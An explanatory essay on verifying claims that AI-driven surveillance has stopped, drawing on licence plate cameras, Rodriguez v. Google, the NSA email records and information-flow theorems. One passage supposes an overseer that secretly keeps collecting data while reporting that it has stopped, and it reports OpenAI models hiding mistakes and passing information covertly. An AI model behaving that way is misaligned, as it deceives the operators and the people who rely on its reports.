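# Verifying that an AI overseer has stopped monitoring people

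## Who watches, who is watched, and what it takes to check a claim

An AI overseer is an artificial intelligence system that observes people and records, analyses or acts on what it observes. Cities, employers and technology companies run such systems, and sometimes they announce that one has stopped. This announcement is a cessation claim, a statement that a given kind of monitoring of given people ended at a given time and has not resumed. Verifying the claim requires evidence other than the word of whoever makes it. This is difficult because most of an overseer's work happens on computers that the people it observes never see.

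On 2 April 2026, the city of Sierra Vista, Arizona, ended its contract with Flock Safety for 16 licence plate readers. Flock had yet to remove the cameras, but city officials said that they were not operational, as Ramanjulu (2026) reported in *Sierra Vista ends contract with Flock*. A driver who passed one of them on 1 April and again on 3 April would have seen no difference, so she could have learned of the change only from the city's statement.

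Such statements have become common. Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* reports that 149 US cities and counties cancelled or rejected contracts, or deactivated cameras, between January and August 2026, more than half of them in August.

### Four kinds of overseer

In a network like Flock's, cameras photograph passing cars, and software turns each picture into a searchable record of the plate and other features, even bumper stickers. Police match these records in real time against "hotlists" of vehicles they are looking for. Jacobs reports in *A number of US cities are pulling the plug on Flock* that one Texas department searched more than 103,000 devices on the network during a single homicide investigation. The scans go to servers the company operates, and Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union attributes the network's power to that centralisation.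 It also complicates any claim that monitoring has stopped, because switching off a camera does not delete the scans already on the servers.

Workplace monitoring is much older than AI. Samuel Bentham invented the panopticon, a circular building in which a few inspectors can watch many people, while overseeing labourers on a Russian estate in the 1780s (*Our Post-Privacy World*, The American Scholar). Present-day equivalents include software that logs office workers' keystrokes and cameras in delivery vans that flag drivers for looking at a phone. Employees usually know the monitoring exists. But the employer owns the device and the records and decides on pay and dismissal, so employees take a risk if they ask for proof that the monitoring has ended.

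Assistants and chat services observe people through what they type. On ChatGPT, automated tools check prompts, replies and uploaded files for harmful content, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, and human reviewers also take part. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline, the US reporting channel for child sexual exploitation. OpenAI also refers users to the police, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives an earlier figure of about 15 to 30 cases in a usual year. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same thing. If they do,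 OpenAI made several times more referrals in one quarter than it used to make in a year, and users who were not referred would have seen no sign of the increase in the chat window.

The general overseer is hypothetical. It would cover all of a person's life and could be far more capable than anyone who tried to audit it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if some discovery made mass destruction so easy that a handful of undeterrable individuals could end civilisation, a state would need to be able to intercept anyone who began to prepare such an act. He illustrates this ability with "High-tech Panopticon", a detailed vignette of a system with the general overseer's reach.

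In the vignette, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name Bostrom deliberately made Orwellian. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI algorithms classify the wearer's activity, hand movements and surroundings in real time. When they detect something suspicious, the system relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Citizens may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost per person fell to about US$140 a year.

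Bostrom adds privacy safeguards to the scheme. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can also redact faces and name tags and release them only when an investigation needs them. AI mechanisms and human supervisors watch the freedom officers for abuse. In a variant, the system anonymises a suspicious feed and sends it to 100 random citizens, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of them vote for a closer look. He also discusses "structured transparency", a design in which the system cannot operate unless several independent stakeholders give permission, and each decision-maker receives only the information that the decision requires. In the paper, he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice and whether such a system would be desirable overall.

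The person wearing a tag cannot check any of these protections. A wearer cannot tell whether the software blurred a picture before an officer saw it, or whether a hundred citizens voted. Bostrom also suggests building the system in advance and leaving most of its capabilities unused until an emergency, which would make the problem worse. Everyone would then live among working sensors, with only the authorities' assurance that nobody was using them fully. Bostrom concedes the danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning from 2013 that such a surveillance architecture would be hard to dismantle. An auditor checking the authorities' assurance would wear a tag too. Encryption would not hide the auditor's notes because, as Bostrom observes, the authorities could see whatever people type and whatever their screens show.

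Coverage this broad might also arrive without a state programme. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) argues that people will give AI assistants access to their messages, accounts and daily lives because the help is useful, and that the assistants will then be able to vouch for their users' character. The argument relies on what economists call unravelling. People with the best records disclose them, which makes everyone else look worse, so the next-best group discloses too, until staying silent looks suspicious. More than 21 million US drivers already share driving data with insurers in exchange for discounts. Whether the effect spreads beyond driving depends on AI assessments becoming cheap and credible, which is a forecast. A user who later withdrew consent would be in the same position as the driver in Sierra Vista, though the sensor might be her own earbud.

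### Overseer, operator and watched person

Every case above involves three parties. The overseer is the AI system. The operator is the company, employer or state body that runs the overseer and can change it. The watched person is someone the overseer observes or could observe. People tend to treat the overseer and the operator as one, as when they ask whether "ChatGPT" keeps a secret, but one can be honest without the other being so.

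An AI system can be honest, in that its statements match the information it has, without knowing whether its operator is monitoring the user. If a chat assistant tells a user that it is not passing the conversation on, that may be a correct report of everything in its own context, while a dishonest operator copies the conversation to another computer without the assistant's knowledge. The assistant can lack this information even when nobody lies. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* summarises a 404 Media investigation, according to which hundreds of contractors read excerpts of real ChatGPT conversations to improve the model's answers. OpenAI filters out identifying details first, but acknowledges that the filter misses some. The practice was not wholly secret, since OpenAI afterwards pointed to a page stating that humans may review content to improve the model. In some of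 the conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange confidential. A chatbot that agreed would have promised something outside its control.

The reverse case is an honest operator with a dishonest AI. An operator could order its overseer to stop monitoring people, believe that it had, and tell the public so, while the system kept collecting data and reported that it had stopped. No public example fits this exactly, but AI models have been reported to behave in related ways. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), OpenAI published six reports in September 2026 on misbehaviour by its own models, which included hiding mistakes from users and using software repositories or websites to exchange information. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual instances and do not measure how often such behaviour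 occurs. It had also known of another episode earlier in the year and chosen not to disclose it, on the ground that it was not a security incident. An operator's disclosure of some failures is therefore weak evidence that it has disclosed all of them.

The operator may be several organizations that know different things. A city that hires a camera company can vouch for its own instructions, but it has to ask the company what happens on the company's servers. Madison Heights, Michigan, asked its supplier for assurances about safeguards, and city officials said the company had been unable to provide them, according to CBS News' *Madison Heights to disconnect city-run Flock license plate reader cameras* (2026).

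### Trust and verification

People trust a claim that monitoring has stopped when they accept it because of their opinion of whoever made it. To verify the claim, they look for evidence that would probably be different if it were false. The verifier may be a watched person, an auditor or a regulator.

Bayes' rule gives the distinction a precise form. Let S stand for "the monitoring has stopped" and E for a piece of evidence. Then:

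odds on S after seeing E = odds on S before × P(E if S is true) / P(E if S is false)

The fraction at the end measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim. In an invented example, a verifier starts at even odds, and the operator would certainly announce that monitoring had stopped if it had, but would also announce it nine times in ten if it had not. The fraction is then 1/0.9, and the announcement raises the verifier's confidence from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. In a second example, also invented, an overseer passes an inspection 95 per cent of the time if it has stopped monitoring and 5 per cent of the time if it has not. A pass raises the same verifier's confidence from 50 per cent to 95 per cent. A sincere-sounding statement can be such weak evidence because a dishonest operator would issue the same one.

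Evidence is independent of the operator to the extent that the operator could not have produced it with the monitoring still running. It is more independent if the verifier chooses which machines to examine and when, and brings the measuring instrument, since a reading from the operator's own dashboard is only another statement by the operator. An inspector whom the operator pays and can dismiss has a reason to overlook things. Bostrom's safeguards differ in their independence. The supervisors who watch the freedom officers could all work for the state that runs the tags, whereas under structured transparency the system needs permission from stakeholders outside any single body's control.

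Residents who live with these systems have drawn the same distinction independently. KETR's *Wylie is getting 'DeFlocked'* (2026) reports that the founder of a local campaign told a council meeting in Wylie, Texas, in August 2026 that once camera data leaves the city, residents have no idea what others do with it until someone carries out an audit. Roark (2017) wants more than an ordinary audit for intelligence agencies and asks that verification of their conduct be independent, technologically sophisticated and "intrusive". Intrusiveness is the contentious requirement, because an agency can usually give a reason why outsiders should not look inside.

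### The basic tools of checking

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a digital file, computed with a public formula that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. An operator can therefore publish the hash of its software in January, and an auditor who receives a copy in June can recompute the hash to check whether the copy is the same. A match does not show which program the cameras were running in between.

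A signer creates a digital signature by combining a message with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A signed statement that monitoring has ended is hard to forge and hard to disown later, but it can still be false.

An append-only log is a record that people can add to but cannot delete from or alter unnoticed. In a simple version, each entry gets a hash, or fingerprint, computed from that entry and the previous hash. This is written hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where H is the hash formula and eₙ is the entry. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so an outsider who kept a copy of a recent one will notice. A transparency log is a public append-only log. The Wylie council wanted disclosure of search logs showing who was searched, when, and by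 which officer. An append-only log would stop anyone from quietly deleting a search afterwards, but it would not reveal a search that the software never entered.

A verifier with black-box access can use only a system's visible inputs and outputs, as a driver or a chat user does. A verifier with white-box access can also examine the code, memory and hardware. Many arrangements fall between the two. For example, a regulator may be allowed to read the logs but not the program. White-box access is stronger, provided that the system examined is the one in use.

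A method is sound if it never reports a property that is absent, so a sound test of whether monitoring has stopped never returns "stopped" while monitoring continues. The inspection in the example above is not fully sound, because a running overseer passes it 5 per cent of the time. A test that always returns "cannot tell" is sound but useless. A declared list of sensors, machines or data copies is complete if it leaves nothing out. (Logicians use "complete" differently, for a system in which every true statement has a proof.) Madison Heights covered the three cameras that the city ran, but businesses and other organisations there have their own contracts with Flock, so even a flawless inspection of those three would not show whether a driver could cross the city without a camera reading her plate. Inspectors can prove a list incomplete by finding one undeclared camera, but they cannot prove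 it complete by inspecting only the cameras on it.

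## What it would mean for monitoring to have stopped

Monitoring consists of several activities, and an operator can stop one while continuing the others. For example, a city like Sierra Vista can switch off its cameras while police can still search the old pictures. Anyone checking a claim that monitoring has stopped first needs to know which activities are said to have stopped, for whom and over what period.

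### The parts of the claim

A full cessation claim has eight parts, and an operator can keep some of them while breaking others.

| Part | What the operator asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No capture | Sensors and software no longer record the person | A microphone keeps listening after its light goes out |
| No transmission | Data about the person no longer leave the device or site | A phone uploads last week's recordings |
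| No storage | The operator holds no data about the person | Old recordings sit unread on a server |
| No analysis | Neither people nor software examine the data | Software compares faces in a live feed and keeps nothing |
| No use | Nobody acts on the data or earns money from them | An insurer sets a premium with last year's driving score |
| No sharing | Nobody outside the operator receives the data | A company gives last year's records to the police |
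| No inference from others | The operator does not work out facts about the person from other people's data | A friend uploads an address book, and the operator learns whom the person knows |
| No power to resume | The operator could not quickly start again | The cameras are off but still on their poles |

Proof that one part of monitoring has stopped sometimes proves that other parts have stopped too, but only for new data. If a camera captured nothing after 1 June, there are no pictures from after that date to store or analyse, but people may still be searching the ones from May. Deleting those, along with whatever a trained model learned from them, is a separate task that needs its own proof.

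Each part also needs limits. Let A(o, p, c, t) mean that organisation o carries out activity A on person p through channel c at time t. The claim that the activity has stopped is then:

for every o in O, p in P, c in C and t from t₀ to t₁: not A(o, p, c, t)

P is the set of people the claim covers. C is the set of channels, such as particular cameras, apps or accounts. The claim runs from t₀, when the activity supposedly ended, to t₁, the last moment the operator vouches for. O is the set of organisations whose conduct the claim covers, which may be the operator alone or may include its suppliers and the police.

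A single counterexample refutes a claim of this form, but proving it requires ruling out monitoring for every combination of organisation, person, channel and time. An operator can make almost any cessation claim true by narrowing it to few enough of these combinations. An inspection cannot cover the time after it takes place, so a statement that monitoring will not return next year is a promise. Evidence from the inspection can show how hard that promise would be to break, but not that the operator will keep it.

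### *Rodriguez v. Google*

In September 2025, a San Francisco jury had to decide what one such claim had led people to expect. Google accounts have a setting called Web & App Activity, with a supplemental switch that covers activity on sites, apps and devices that use Google services. Anibal Rodriguez and other users sued in 2020, alleging that Google kept collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps after they turned the setting off.

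The data travelled through software development kits, ready-made code that app makers build into their products. ITWeb names two of them, Firebase and Google Mobile Ads, which millions of apps use for analytics and advertising. The plaintiffs named Uber, Venmo and Instagram among the apps, according to PYMNTS. A user could turn the setting off in her Google account, open an app with no obvious connection to Google, and still send data to Google's servers.

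The case covered about 98 million users and 174 million devices. The jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy under the California constitution and for intrusion upon seclusion, a common-law privacy wrong, but not liable under a state law on access to computer data. The jury awarded $425,651,947, while the plaintiffs had requested roughly $31 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* puts the award at about $4 per class member.

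Google denied wrongdoing and argued that the data were not tied to anyone's identity. They were pseudonymous, with a code in place of a name, and Google said it kept them in encrypted systems, not connected to users' accounts. The company also argued that it had told users the truth. It had said they could control what was saved "in your Google Account", and it argued that users would have understood that this did not cover data stored elsewhere. On that reading, Google had promised only that the switch would stop data from being saved in the account.

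Users had understood the switch as an end to collection. The order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026) cites a survey, commissioned by Google, in which participants expected the switch to stop Google from saving their activity. It also quotes a Google employee who wrote that the company's disclosures gave people a "false sense of security", and another document that described them as "intentionally vague". The jury rejected the defence that users had consented. Judge Richard Seeborg suggested this may have been because users would have had to infer what Google was doing from what its wording left out.

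The argument about identity deserves more weight than the verdict might suggest. If Google could not connect the records to named people, it could do less to any one of them. Rodriguez testified that data from the Target shopping app did not greatly concern him. But his phone also had an app for managing sleep apnoea and another that connected to cameras in his home, and he feared that Google could combine such data and work out who he was. The verdict did not depend on whether it could, because the plaintiffs argued that collecting data after promising not to was offensive in itself. Seeborg relied on the same point in August 2026 when he refused to set the verdict aside. *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that the judge would not separate what the data contained from what Google had told users about collecting them.

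After the trial, the plaintiffs asked for something close to a complete stop. They wanted Google to stop collecting and saving the data, delete what it had, and destroy any algorithms, models and services it had built or modified with that data. They also wanted an independent monitor to check that Google complied, and $2.36 billion in disgorgement, the surrender of profits from a wrong.

Seeborg refused all of it on 30 January 2026. He held that the plaintiffs could not fall back on disgorgement after a jury had awarded less in damages than they wanted, and that they had not supported their estimate of Google's profits. On the injunction, he reasoned that Google had broken the law by misdescribing the data collection, not by collecting the data, and that it had since corrected the description. Its account page now states that, whatever users' settings, Google "can collect and use data that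 is not associated with your account". The plaintiffs objected that "can" leaves users unsure whether Google collects the data. Seeborg thought it clear enough that Google might or might not collect it and that, "either way, the user has no say".

An operator that falsely claims to have stopped monitoring can correct this by ending the monitoring or by withdrawing the claim. Google withdrew the claim. It had argued, CNA reported, that an order blocking the collection would "cripple" an analytics service that millions of app developers rely on. The court acknowledged that nothing prevented Google from continuing to profit from data it had collected illegally, but held that the damages already compensated users for that. Users are now better informed, but the ruling did not end the collection or provide for an outside monitor.

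Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September 2026 but had not yet presented its arguments to the appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026). ITWeb reports that the company has told users it is splitting Web & App Activity into separate settings for Search services and Google Play, so anyone who says a user has turned tracking "off" now has to specify which setting she changed.

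### The NSA's email records

Google and its users disagreed about what a switch covered, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) made an apparently accurate claim about a named programme. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency began collecting metadata from Americans' emails in bulk, which showed who wrote to whom and when but not what they wrote. The programme became public in 2013. Mother Jones' *NSA Claims That It Has Stopped Collecting Bulk Domestic Email Records* (2013) quotes an Obama administration spokesman as saying that it had ended in 2011 "for operational and resource reasons" and had not restarted.

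Two years later, the New York Times obtained a report by the NSA's inspector general through a freedom of information lawsuit. According to *File Says N.S.A. Found Way to Replace Email Program* (Savage, 2015), the report listed four reasons for the agency's decision to end the programme and purge the data. One was that "other authorities", meaning other legal powers, could meet some of the same needs. The government had blacked out the other three.

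One of those powers was bulk collection abroad. Emails between Americans often pass through cables in other countries, where the NSA operates largely outside the jurisdiction of the court that had supervised the domestic programme. The agency had long forbidden its analysts to use Americans' data from this source, but it dropped the rule in November 2010, about a year before the domestic programme ended. The other power came from a 2008 law that permits warrantless surveillance on US soil of chosen foreigners abroad. Their correspondence includes messages to and from Americans, so the agency could learn about Americans it had never targeted.

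The official statement was therefore true of the programme, but a listener would have been wrong to conclude that the NSA no longer analysed Americans' email links. Timothy Edgar, a former privacy official in the intelligence services, argues in *Bulk NSA Internet Program Shows the Complete Incoherence of Surveillance Law* (2015) that the change also weakened oversight, because only lawyers within the executive branch review the NSA's overseas programmes. He also believes that the agency could get all the internet metadata it needed through foreign collection. The inspector general is more cautious, referring only to "certain" requirements. The documents establish that the NSA had a substitute, but not that it reached every person the old programme had covered.

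The date of a claim that monitoring has stopped also matters, because monitoring can resume. President Bush halted the email programme in 2004 after the Justice Department questioned its legality, and it resumed once the intelligence court had secretly approved it. The NSA suspended it again after violations of the court's limits came to light in 2009, restarted it in mid-2010 and closed it in 2011. Someone who learned at the end of 2009 that the collection had stopped would have been out of date by mid-2010.

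In a related programme, for telephone records, the government accounted for capture, storage and analysis separately. Bulk collection of these records under the old rules ended on 28 November 2015. The government then explained, in *Minimization Procedures Applicable to the Retention of Bulk Metadata*, that it no longer analysed the existing records but still had to keep them, because people had sued over the programme and courts had ordered it to preserve evidence. A verifier can at least tell from this account which facts to check.

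### Paused alerts in New Orleans

Project NOLA, a private non-profit founded by a former police officer, runs more than 5,000 cameras in New Orleans, about 200 of which can recognise faces in live video. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) describes how software compares passers-by with "hot lists" of around 250 people and a computer voice alerts staff when it finds a match. For about two years, the system also sent alerts directly to police officers' phones through an app. A city ordinance appeared to prohibit this, and on 8 April 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn off the automated alerts until she was sure they were lawful.

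Automatic alerts to the New Orleans police stopped, but Project NOLA kept matching faces. Reason's *New Orleans Police Secretly Used Prohibited Facial Recognition Surveillance for Years* reports that its staff kept receiving matches and passed the locations of wanted people to the police by phone call, text and email. Automatic alerts to the Louisiana State Police and federal authorities also continued. In December, Project NOLA's founder, Bryan Lagarde, said he still sent the city police "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted someone they were looking for. According to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*, the police could by then also watch the cameras live again, after Project NOLA had withdrawn that access in September over an unrelated dispute about homicide footage.

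The order ended only one way of sharing one kind of result with one organisation. People walking down Bourbon Street in May still had their faces compared with the same lists as in March. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the order first covered only the police district that includes the French Quarter and was extended to the whole city a few weeks later.

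Kirkpatrick's statement was still accurate, as far as the reporting shows, but it was narrow. She had said that she would not allow real-time alerts to her officers until she knew they were within the law. That was the claim that mattered under the ordinance, which restricts what the city's police may do, but residents who wanted to know whether the cameras still recognised them needed a statement from Project NOLA. Project NOLA is a private body, so it falls outside many of the public records rules that apply to city systems. Bruce Reilly, who works for the advocacy group Voice of the Experienced, still counted its network among the city's surveillance systems in The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026).

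### Whether observation by a machine counts

Someone could reply that nothing had happened to most people on Bourbon Street, since software had scanned their faces but no person had learned anything about them. The American judge Richard Posner made the best-known argument of this kind in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), where he wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He had in mind an intelligence agency that gathers far more data than its staff could read. Computers search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter, and human officers look only at the results. Posner concluded that this sifting protects privacy because it keeps most private data away from human readers, and he added, in a passage that TeachPrivacy quotes, that a computer "is not a sentient being".

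The philosopher Kevin Macnish offers a more careful basis for a similar view. On his access account, people lose privacy only when someone accesses information about them, not merely when they lose control of it. In his example, someone leaves a diary in a café and returns to find it in front of a stranger who has not opened it. The owner lost control of the diary for a while, but her privacy is intact because nobody learned what was in it. The same reasoning implies that an agency storing records that nobody reads has not yet reduced anyone's privacy. Macnish does not infer that the storage is acceptable, since it can still frighten people or expose them to misuse later.

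This position is partly right. A spam filter processes every message in an inbox, and few people feel that it spies on them. They might feel differently if the same kind of software read the same mail and reported suspicious messages to their employer. This suggests that people often mind what happens after the analysis, which a machine can trigger without any human having read the message.

The ACLU replies to Posner's side that whether a computer or a human does the scrutinising is not the most important question. It accepts that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters, because a more intelligent observer, human or machine, notices more, and subtler, things about a person. This reply has become stronger as software has improved. Posner's argument relied on a crude search that passed a small share of the data to an officer who understood it. An AI overseer can also do much of the officer's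 work, including summarising a conversation, judging whether the speaker is dangerous and contacting the police. A human who reads only its conclusion may see very little private data, but the AI has still examined the speaker thoroughly.

Macnish's account leaves room for this reply if a machine can have access in the relevant sense. Posner's does not, because he ties the issue to sentience. Whether or not he is right about privacy, his view makes verification difficult. If only a sentient observer can monitor someone, whether an advanced overseer monitors anybody depends on whether it is conscious. Auditors have no instrument for measuring consciousness, but they can look for evidence of whether software processed a recording.

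The dispute also extends to ordinary words such as "collected". The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, quotes US defence rules under which electronic data count as "collected" only after processing has made them intelligible. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, compared the NSA's holdings to a library in which people open very few of the books. Schneier imagines a friend who has thousands of books at home but, by this definition, has collected only the ones he has read. An agency that used the word this way could store everyone's messages and truthfully deny collecting them.

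An operator that claims to have stopped monitoring can avoid the philosophical question by stating separately what its software does and what people do. An operator that agrees with Posner can say that its software still scans every message but that no employee reads them. Readers who disagree with him will then know that, by their own standard, the monitoring continues.

### From a vague promise to a claim that can fail

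Suppose that a city with a facial recognition network announces, "We no longer monitor you." Almost no discovery would force it to withdraw the statement, because it could always reply that it had meant something else by "monitor", or by "we". An invented version that an auditor could test might read as follows:

> Since 06:00 on 1 March, neither the city, its police, its camera contractor nor anyone they give access to has captured, transmitted, stored or analysed images of any person through the 212 cameras on the attached list. This applies to analysis by software as well as by people. On 1 March the contractor held 30 days of recordings and the face data its software had computed from them. It deleted both by 31 March, and nobody used or shared them in the meantime. Since 1 March, none of these organisations has identified or tracked anyone in the city with images or tips from other people's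 cameras. The cameras are still in place, and the contractor could restart them within a day. This statement covers the period up to 30 June.

A picture dated 2 March from a listed camera would now refute the claim, as would a face match that the contractor's software made in April, even if no employee ever opened it. The phrase about anyone with access covers alerts like those that kept reaching state and federal police in New Orleans. The sentence about other people's cameras covers unsolicited tips, and also what the NSA did when it ended one programme and relied on another source.

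In the statement, the city also admits that it has kept the power to resume monitoring. This is more useful to residents than silence because they can judge how soon the claim could go out of date. An official might be tempted to leave out that admission, or the claim that face data has been deleted, since deletion is much harder to demonstrate than a disabled camera. Without the deletion claim, the statement would be weaker but still honest, provided that the city also stopped telling people that it no longer monitors them.

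## Why the people watched cannot tell from their own position

An auditor with access to the contractor's servers could test the invented statement about the city's 212 cameras line by line. A resident has much less to work with. She can look at the cameras, walk past them, read what the city publishes, and wait to see whether anything happens to her. The argument that this is not enough has five premises:

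1. Observation need not change anything that the watched person can notice.
2. She sees only what the overseer and its operator let out.
3. Every report that monitoring has stopped comes from the overseer, the operator or instruments they control.
4. Nobody can show from outside that a list of sensors and data copies is complete.
5. A stop that is real today can end tomorrow without her noticing.

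If monitoring leaves no trace that a person can detect, and she learns only what the operator releases, then whatever she finds is about as likely with the monitoring running as without it. The likelihood ratio of her evidence is close to 1, so she should hardly change her mind. She could try to check every sensor herself, but without a complete list she cannot know when she has finished, and the monitoring could restart after she checks. Each of these premises fails in some cases, and those cases matter because any method of verification has to make at least one premise false.

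### Marks, leaks and outside checks

A camera records light that has already bounced off a person, and a server copies a chat message after it has left the sender's phone. Neither act changes anything on that person's side. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012), a paper on the foundations of physics, follows the physicist Rolf Landauer in assuming that all information is physically encoded. If so, storing an image must alter some piece of matter elsewhere. An inspector in the data centre could look for that alteration, but the person in the image usually can't, because she isn't there.

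A better objection is that people keep records in order to use them, and those recorded can often see the effects. A driver may notice that her insurance premium has gone up, or a police officer may knock on her door. Whether such signs are enough depends on how reliably and quickly they appear. In *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, Bollig (2026) defines an observer as knowing that something has happened if it happened in every possible run of the system that fits what she has seen.

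Bollig applies this to several small systems in which an error occurs out of the observer's sight. The error could equally be a recording. In one system, a visible alarm always follows two steps after the hidden event, so an observer who sees no alarm by then knows that the event did not happen. In another, the visible signal is the same whether or not the event occurs, so she never finds out. In a third, the alarm always comes eventually, but the delay has no upper limit, so she will learn of any event that happened but can never conclude from silence that none did. An operator that stores recordings in case they turn out to be useful resembles the third system at best, and the second if nobody ever uses them.

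A system's outputs can reveal more than its operator intends, so the claim that she sees only what the operator lets out also needs qualifying. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a test for whether a language model's training data included a given text. The test needs few queries and uses only changes in the model's output, yet it rivals several methods that require full access to the model. However, the operator can block this test. It requires the user to write the beginning of the model's answer, which some providers no longer allow for newer models, and a provider could also deliberately disturb the outputs. Even when the test works, its results alone cannot prove that a provider trained on particular data.

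People also disclose secrets, as happened with Google's internal emails and the NSA's email programme. A watched person cannot arrange such disclosures when she needs them. They are also much better evidence that monitoring exists than that it has ended, because most systems still running go undisclosed in any given week.

One reply to the claim that every report comes from the operator's side is that cryptographic calculations can replace some of the reliance on the operator's word. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which a phone, before uploading data, checks which server programs will be able to read it and under what restrictions. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (2025) proposes protocols that let a third party repeatedly check that a running system obeys a rule, without seeing the system's internals or data.

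This makes the premise false for data that travel by the protected route. It does not help with a camera across the street that records without the phone's permission, or with a second recorder that the operator keeps outside the protocol. Even on the protected route, the analytics system is supposed to discard uploaded data after a set time, but its designers concede that enforcement of the time limit "is not verifiable". A phone can therefore verify how the servers will process its data, but not whether they have deleted it.

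The difficulty with lists has a mathematical counterpart. In 1956, Edward Moore proved that no finite series of observations can determine every output that a black box could give to every input. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* concludes that observers can set a minimum on a system's size, by showing that it has certain parts, but can never set a maximum. Likewise, a resident who searches her street for cameras can show that some are there, but not that she has found them all.

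Moore's machines are abstract, though, while cameras hang in physical places with boundaries. Someone who takes a small room apart can be fairly sure of finding every microphone in it. This argument is weakest for data, since a copy of a recording can be on any computer in the world. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty with sites that a state has not declared.

Moore's theorem also applies to restarts. According to *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), it implies that the next output of any black box can be a complete surprise, however long the record of past outputs. A camera that has been idle for a year can start recording this evening, much as the NSA twice restarted its email programme in secret. Some restarts are easier to notice, because a camera that has been taken off its pole has to be put back up. A restart is easiest to hide when it takes only a command to software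 already in place, as it would with Bostrom's freedom tags.

### Noninterference and two impossibility theorems

The informal argument leaves open whether a cleverer test might succeed. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) answer this question for tests that use only a system's inputs and outputs. They wanted to know how outsiders can find out what websites do with visitors' data, such as whether Google chooses ads based on earlier searches. Most research on information flow in computers was meant to help people build their own secure systems, so it assumed that the analyst had the program. An outsider has no model of the program, cannot observe or set its internal state, and has little control over its surroundings. She can see some outputs and choose some inputs.

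The property at issue is noninterference, which the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced. It divides inputs and outputs into two classes, H for high and L for low, after levels of security clearance. H covers the sensitive inputs, and L covers what an ordinary user can supply and see. Let q(i) be everything that system q outputs after a sequence of inputs i, and let vis() keep only the L part of a sequence. The system has noninterference from H to L if:

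for all input sequences i₁ and i₂: if vis(i₁) = vis(i₂), then vis(q(i₁)) = vis(q(i₂))

A system is free of interference if any two histories that differ only in their sensitive (H) inputs produce the same visible (L) outputs. For a street camera, the H inputs are the scenes it films, and the L output might be a small status light. The inputs need not be secret from the watched person, who knows that she walked past. She wants to know whether walking past changed the visible output.

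Tschantz and colleagues prove two theorems:

- Theorem 1: any black-box analysis that ever returns a positive verdict of interference is unsound.
- Theorem 2: any black-box analysis that ever returns a positive verdict of noninterference is unsound, provided that there are at least two possible H inputs and two possible L outputs.

A black-box test can therefore be sound only if it never returns a positive verdict. The theorems hold for systems without randomness, and even when the analyst can see every input and output.

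Two toy cameras, each with a light that can be green or amber, show how the proof of Theorem 2 works. The discarding camera deletes every image at once, and its light is always green. The recording camera keeps the first image it takes after it is switched on. Its light stays green permanently if that image shows a person and turns amber permanently if it shows an empty street. If a resident is standing in front of the camera when it starts, the light will be green whichever camera it is and whatever she does afterwards. Both cameras give her the same readings, so a test that clears the discarding camera must also clear the recording one. That verdict is false for the recording camera, because its light would have turned amber if the street had been empty at the start.

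She could expose the recording camera by switching it off, stepping aside and switching it on again, but she doesn't control it. People who test their own software rely on this kind of reset. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses it to audit programs for differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. The audit records a run of the program, restores the random number generator to its earlier state, and runs the program again on different private data. If any step that should not depend on those data gives a different result, the program has a leak. A visitor to a website cannot reset it this way. Google's advertising system, for example, keeps a record of earlier visits, so her second visit continues the first instead of repeating it.

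Theorem 1 works in the opposite direction. Suppose the light turns amber each time the resident waves, and she concludes that the camera is responding to its images. However often she waves, a camera that discards its images could have shown amber at the same moments by following a timer, so her conclusion could be false.

After fifty waves at random moments, nobody would take the timer seriously as an explanation. This is consistent with the theorem, because soundness as defined here allows no false verdicts, however improbable. Tschantz and colleagues go on to show that statistical experiments can still detect interference with a small, known risk of error, but they leave detecting noninterference to future work.

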